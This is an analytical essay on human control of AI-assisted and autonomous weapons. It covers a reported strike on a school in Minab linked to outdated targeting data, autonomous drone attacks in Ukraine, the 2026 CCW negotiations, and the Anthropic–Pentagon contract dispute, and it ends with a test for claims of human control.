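The evidence so far suggests that the error began in the database. A planner with a paper map and the same record would also have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. This is the main argument of those who blame people rather than AI. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also traces the cause to decisions throughout the targeting process, and says a chatbot probably did not play a decisive part.

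That does not rule out Maven as a contributing cause. Staff see the database through the software, so what it displays, ranks and connects affects whether they notice an old record. It also lets them act on many more records, so the same share of wrong records leads to more wrong strikes. Current and former Pentagon officials worried that attacks could proceed too quickly for analysts to keep information current, according to Newser. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, but that programming may have allowed them to pass on a target whose record was ten years out of date.

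Investigators could settle much of the dispute by replaying the case with the analyst's note attached to the record. If Maven then dropped the school as a target, the missing note would be the main cause. A log of the case should also show whether Maven proposed the site or an officer entered it, and who dismissed the alerts. The Pentagon has not said whether it has such a log or has tried a replay.

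### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

American officials say that people approved the targets in Iran. Two attacks in Ukraine apparently involved less human control, because nobody approved targeting the particular people who died.

The attack by ten drones near Bakhmut is probably the first in which fully autonomous drones killed people. Ars Technica, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites, reported in June 2026 that it was a one-time Ukrainian test and that the dead were Russian soldiers. According to the public account, people chose the area and software chose the targets. That account relies heavily on the drones' maker, which has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Nobody has published the drones' logs or an independent examination.

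The second attack, in July 2026, killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who draws on the New York Times, Russian operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. A forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

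The lack of a link shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that software chose to attack civilians. A navigation failure seems to have caused the deaths, and that could also happen to an older guided missile. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object, so better software might have made an attack on an unlawful target more accurate.

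Both cases show how hard it is to monitor a weapon that destroys itself and sends nothing back. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts the link, nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. This slightly overstates the problem, since investigators learned a good deal from the Zaporizhzhia wreck. But they were on the side that was attacked, and the force that launches a drone seldom recovers the wreck. That force can send a second drone to film the attack, or regularly fire a few munitions from the same batch on a range with recorders attached. It should count any attack it cannot observe as unresolved rather than as a success.

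### Are existing duties to investigate enough?

States already have to investigate suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people accused of the gravest breaches, and armed forces have their own procedures for lesser failures. A defender of the present system can point out that the first American inquiry into Minab reportedly identified the outdated data within two weeks, without any new law on AI. Detailed logs are also risky, because an enemy who obtained them could learn which disguises work.

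However, the duty does not cover ordinary software errors. A strike on an empty barn, or an alert that an operator dismissed without consequences, is not a suspected crime, so nobody has to examine it. Such cases are much more common than disasters, and examining them could reveal the same fault earlier. In Minab, the reported pattern of ignored alerts would have been worth investigating before anyone died.

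Criminal law also depends heavily on what a person knew or intended. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and a United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. To decide whether an individual is guilty, a court would need to know what that person saw on the screen. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that courts will convict a commander whose autonomous weapon kills unforeseeably. Logs and incident reports would weaken the defence that a failure was unforeseeable, because a commander who has read about similar failures cannot easily make that claim.

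Militaries therefore have strong reason to keep logs, and to encrypt them and store them away from the front in case of capture. Public reporting has to be argued for separately, because a force could keep perfect logs and publish nothing. In Minab, the delay seems to be in publication rather than in finding the cause. Airwars, working from outside Iran, has published the names and ages of the dead, while the Pentagon has not acknowledged any deaths.

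A public report need not help an enemy if it leaves out the error rates and the algorithm. It could still give the date and place, the number of civilians harmed, whether the cause was an old record, a software fault or a human decision, and whether the force suspended the system. The Senate's draft defence bill would create a central store of failures, but this would not by itself inform other users of the same software, such as NATO. Unless the Pentagon has briefed its allies privately, they know about the ignored alerts only from the press.

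## Human control in treaty talks and supplier contracts

Outsiders seldom see an armed force's logs, so most of what they know about human control comes from promises. Governments that support a treaty on autonomous weapons and governments that oppose one both promise human control, and companies that sell AI to armed forces have begun to write it into contracts. The value of these promises depends on who defines control and who can check it.

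### One demand, opposite conclusions

In September 2026, a week after the CCW's expert group adopted its final report, states met to prepare for the convention's review conference in November. Most of the positions below come from an automatic transcript of that meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's position comes from a UN transcript of the expert group's last day, and the Red Cross's comes from two ICRC documents, *Autonomous weapons* (2026) and an August working paper.

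| | On human control | On new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control | Negotiate a binding protocol now |
| ICRC | States must act to preserve "meaningful human control" | A binding treaty that goes beyond existing law |
| United States | Control and human judgement are needed to comply with IHL | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies |
| Russia | Important, but each state should choose its forms and methods | No convincing case for new prohibitions |
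| Turkey | The phrase sets no legal standard beyond IHL | No binding instrument, and no step towards one |
| China | Not mentioned in its short statement | Rules developed within the CCW, by consensus |

Under Russia's position, the government that fields a weapon also decides what counts as controlling it. Turkey's position is less open-ended because it ties control to IHL, but it adds nothing to what that law already requires. Turkey also said that the report does not demand constant, direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use, but few treaty supporters ask for that. The ICRC's proposals rely heavily on limits that people set before launch, so the disagreement is mostly about whether such limits should be compulsory.

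Opponents argue that IHL already covers every weapon. India added that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and that states face different security threats. Supporters reply that the law was not written for automated targeting, which can be true even if it covers every weapon. Austria raised a more practical concern about "a myriad of national approaches". For example, two states could accept the same rule on precautions, but one might let a munition search for 20 minutes and the other for six hours, and existing law does not specify how long is too long.

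### What the experts cut

The group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is officially dated 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th after the chair stopped the clock. In that last week, states removed much of the content of earlier drafts. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the June 2026 draft. Human Rights Watch lists further changes.

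| Subject | Drafts before the final week | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Performance | The system must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Removed |
| Effects | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Removed |
| Number of engagements | Limited | Removed |
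| Changes in flight | No material change to targets or mission without a human | Removed |
| Changes to the design | A new review if they affect targeting | Removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | None for systems that cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. According to Hankyoreh 21, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" had no clear meaning. The University of Nottingham's delegation then offered definitions. It defined traceability, for example, as recording and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An investigator would need a similar log after a strike on the wrong building, so the term can be made precise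 enough to test.

Turkey argued that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that. The July draft had required only that functions be "adequately" predictable and reliable, which the ICRC considered essential for making human control meaningful. A force could meet this requirement by setting an error limit for each kind of terrain. Without the requirement, a commander may have full authority over a munition without knowing how often it confuses lorries with launchers.

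In the clause on effects, Israel wanted to keep the word "limited" and drop "anticipated", because IHL requires commanders to make a reasonable assessment with the information they have, and surprises are common in war. Additional Protocol I supports Israel on the wording, since its rule against indiscriminate attacks refers to weapons whose effects cannot be "limited". But the rule on proportionality concerns the harm a commander expects, and a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects at all cannot weigh that harm against the military advantage. The United States objected that another clause already required states to obey the law. That clause remains, but testers can check much less against it.

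Some of the cuts had a procedural cause. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss but accepted it. Other provisions were cut very late. Hours before adoption, Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph about mission parameters, and France later listed limits on a system's power to change those parameters among the missing elements.

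### "Control and human judgement"

Delegations fought over the change in word order. In "human judgement and control", the adjective naturally covers both nouns, whereas in "control and human judgement", only the judgement is clearly human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, had asked states to attach "human" to both. According to Hankyoreh 21, Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep the original order, out of concern that control might otherwise need no human involvement.

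Pakistan had earlier proposed distinguishing judgement from control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the force has taken every feasible precaution. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. If a commander carefully assesses a village at dawn and then releases a munition that nobody can recall, the commander has exercised judgement but has little control by the afternoon. Under the adopted wording, a state could argue that the munition's timer and boundary provide the control.

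Such devices protect people, and a timer is often more reliable than a tired supervisor, but it cannot detect a refugee convoy. Italy summarized the report as saying that control may be direct or indirect, which fits a munition that people constrain before launch and then leave alone.

The United States praised these paragraphs as "critical advances" that explain how control and human judgement relate to each other and to the law. Human Rights Watch also welcomed the report for affirming that "human control and judgment" are required, the word order it had wanted, but Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying them. States settled much of this part of the text in informal sessions, so the public record does not fully show who conceded what.

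The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is stronger than its provisions on control. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. The chair stated on the record that the definition depends on capability, and that the group had rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. It would therefore cover a drone that can attack alone, even if its owner's policy requires an operator to approve each shot. The American exemption from senior review instead depends on design, covering a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode designed for autonomous attack.

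The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" when they identify a particular formation. Naming a category such as "all launchers of this model" does not qualify, because the system then decides which objects to attack.

EJIL: Talk! points out that because the definition covers components "operating together", it may extend to sensors and headquarters software that feed information to a weapon. States might then have to include them in weapons reviews, which would partly close the gap that now lets advisory software escape legal review. It is unclear whether the experts intended this.

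### The November decision

Support for a treaty grew quickly in the year before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states called the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' mid-conference tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is not directly comparable because, according to Jurist, those 98 states either support a binding instrument or are open to one.

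Any party to the CCW can block a decision, even one that a majority supports. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the central sentence changed during the conference, which began on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
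| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. States approved a draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, that gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. States will decide whether it is legally binding only after that. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons.

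The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". This claim has some basis, because the previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, whereas the new one covers the instrument itself. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also presented the outcome as an opening, but noted that states with the technology were reluctant to be bound. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold, whose organisation publishes in favour of a treaty, concluded that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW.

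The sceptics have the stronger argument. A state that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can refuse "binding" in 2028, and nobody has given it a reason to change its mind. The alternative, a separate treaty outside the CCW, also has a drawback. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks for similar reasons. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard for its members and put pressure on other states, but it would not directly limit the armed forces most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

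### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because no treaty is in place, many of the written limits come from national policy and purchase contracts. Contracts became a public issue in early 2026. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's language model Claude, and the company refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Its chief executive gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), which uses the government's newer name for the Department of Defense. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered joint research to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records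 into a detailed picture of anyone's life, partly because the law has not caught up.

The Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use, in line with the strategy Defense Secretary Hegseth had issued in January. Officials said they had no interest in either use, but a supplier could not dictate what the armed forces may lawfully do. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed more about who would decide what was allowed if the Pentagon's plans changed than about its immediate plans. That matters because American policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so "lawful use" can include them.

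The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts. It made two designations under different laws, and the cases went to different courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

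The two decisions point in opposite directions but do not strictly contradict each other, since they concern separate designations under separate laws. The security argument also matters beyond this dispute, because a supplier that retrains a model can change how it behaves after testers have approved it. But this is true of any company that updates a model, whatever its contract permits, so the risk alone is not a reason to treat suppliers with usage limits differently.

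### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 and described it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Axios reported the same month that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful use for classified work.

| | General permission | Limit on autonomous weapons | What backs the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
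| Anthropic's proposed terms | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons, even where policy allows them | The contract |
| OpenAI's published terms | All lawful purposes | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safety software and its cleared staff |
| xAI's reported terms | All lawful use | None reported | Law and Pentagon policy |

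OpenAI's limit sounds close to Anthropic's, but it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to law and policy as they stood when the parties signed it, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. However, the standard in place at signing already permitted autonomous attacks. In March, after critics questioned the first version, OpenAI also added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

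Its technical limit to cloud use may do more, because a model that runs only in the cloud cannot steer a munition whose radio link is jammed. The model could still choose a target at headquarters and pass the coordinates to a weapon. A person might approve them after only a glance, and none of these contracts would settle whether that review was enough.

### Should suppliers set the limits?

The strongest reason to let suppliers limit how their products are used is that they may know about faults before any officer does. A developer may have seen its model invent facts, or recommend a strike in one run out of ten. If the company then warns "do not use this to select targets", it is setting a limit based on what it knows, as the launcher software's specification did when it excluded snow. It also has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses. A supplier can act at once, whereas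 the CCW may take until the end of 2028 to decide whether its text is binding.

The first objection to supplier limits on military use is that voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly, but not a company's directors. A supplier might reinterpret its terms in the middle of a war, or threaten to withdraw a system that soldiers depend on. Its limits may also reflect commercial interests or the views of a small group of people. The Pentagon argues that Congress and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do.

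That is a good argument for giving public institutions the final decision, but a weaker one for a contract without limits. The government can reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, and the supplier can refuse to sell. The two courts disagreed about whether the government may also exclude the supplier from other business.

Company limits have a more basic weakness: they protect people only as long as no competitor will sell without them, and OpenAI and xAI were both available. They are also hard to enforce when the user is a military working in secret. If Amodei did not know how the armed forces had used Claude in Iran, Anthropic could hardly have known whether they kept to its terms. A law passed by Congress would cover every supplier and could provide for inspectors. Until there is one, supplier limits are most useful when they are based on test results that the company shares with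 the buyer, and when the contract sets out in advance what happens if the two disagree during an operation.

### A test for claims of human control

Five questions can be put to anyone who claims that humans control a system, whether a defence ministry, a diplomat or a company.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer that should cause doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A named role with authority over this attack or this defined mission | "The chain of command" |
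| What do they know? | Error rates for these conditions, the date of the latest image, the expected number of civilians | The software's confidence score alone |
| How long do they have? | Logged review times and the number of recommendations per reviewer | An average across a whole campaign |
| What can they stop? | Tests of refusal, recall and shutdown, including under jamming | A veto that depends on a working radio link |
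| Who checks? | Someone outside the unit, with access to the logs and power to suspend the system | The people who chose the targets |

A claim does not need the same answers for every weapon. The crew of a ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond, so it makes most of its decisions beforehand, and the second question matters more than the third. For a munition that nobody can recall, the answer to the fourth question is "nothing after launch", and strict limits on area and time have to compensate for that.

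Russia's position leaves all five questions to the state that owns the weapon. OpenAI's published terms partly address the fifth, through the company's own staff and software, but leave the first three to the Pentagon. The September report would have helped answer the second and fifth if states had kept the provisions on predictability and traceability.

The statement that a human made the final decisions in the 2026 war with Iran only roughly answers the first question and doesn't address the others. Reports of an outdated record and ignored alerts suggest a poor answer to the second question for the school in Minab. How long anyone spent on the target is not public, and the Pentagon had not published the inquiry into its own strike as of late November.
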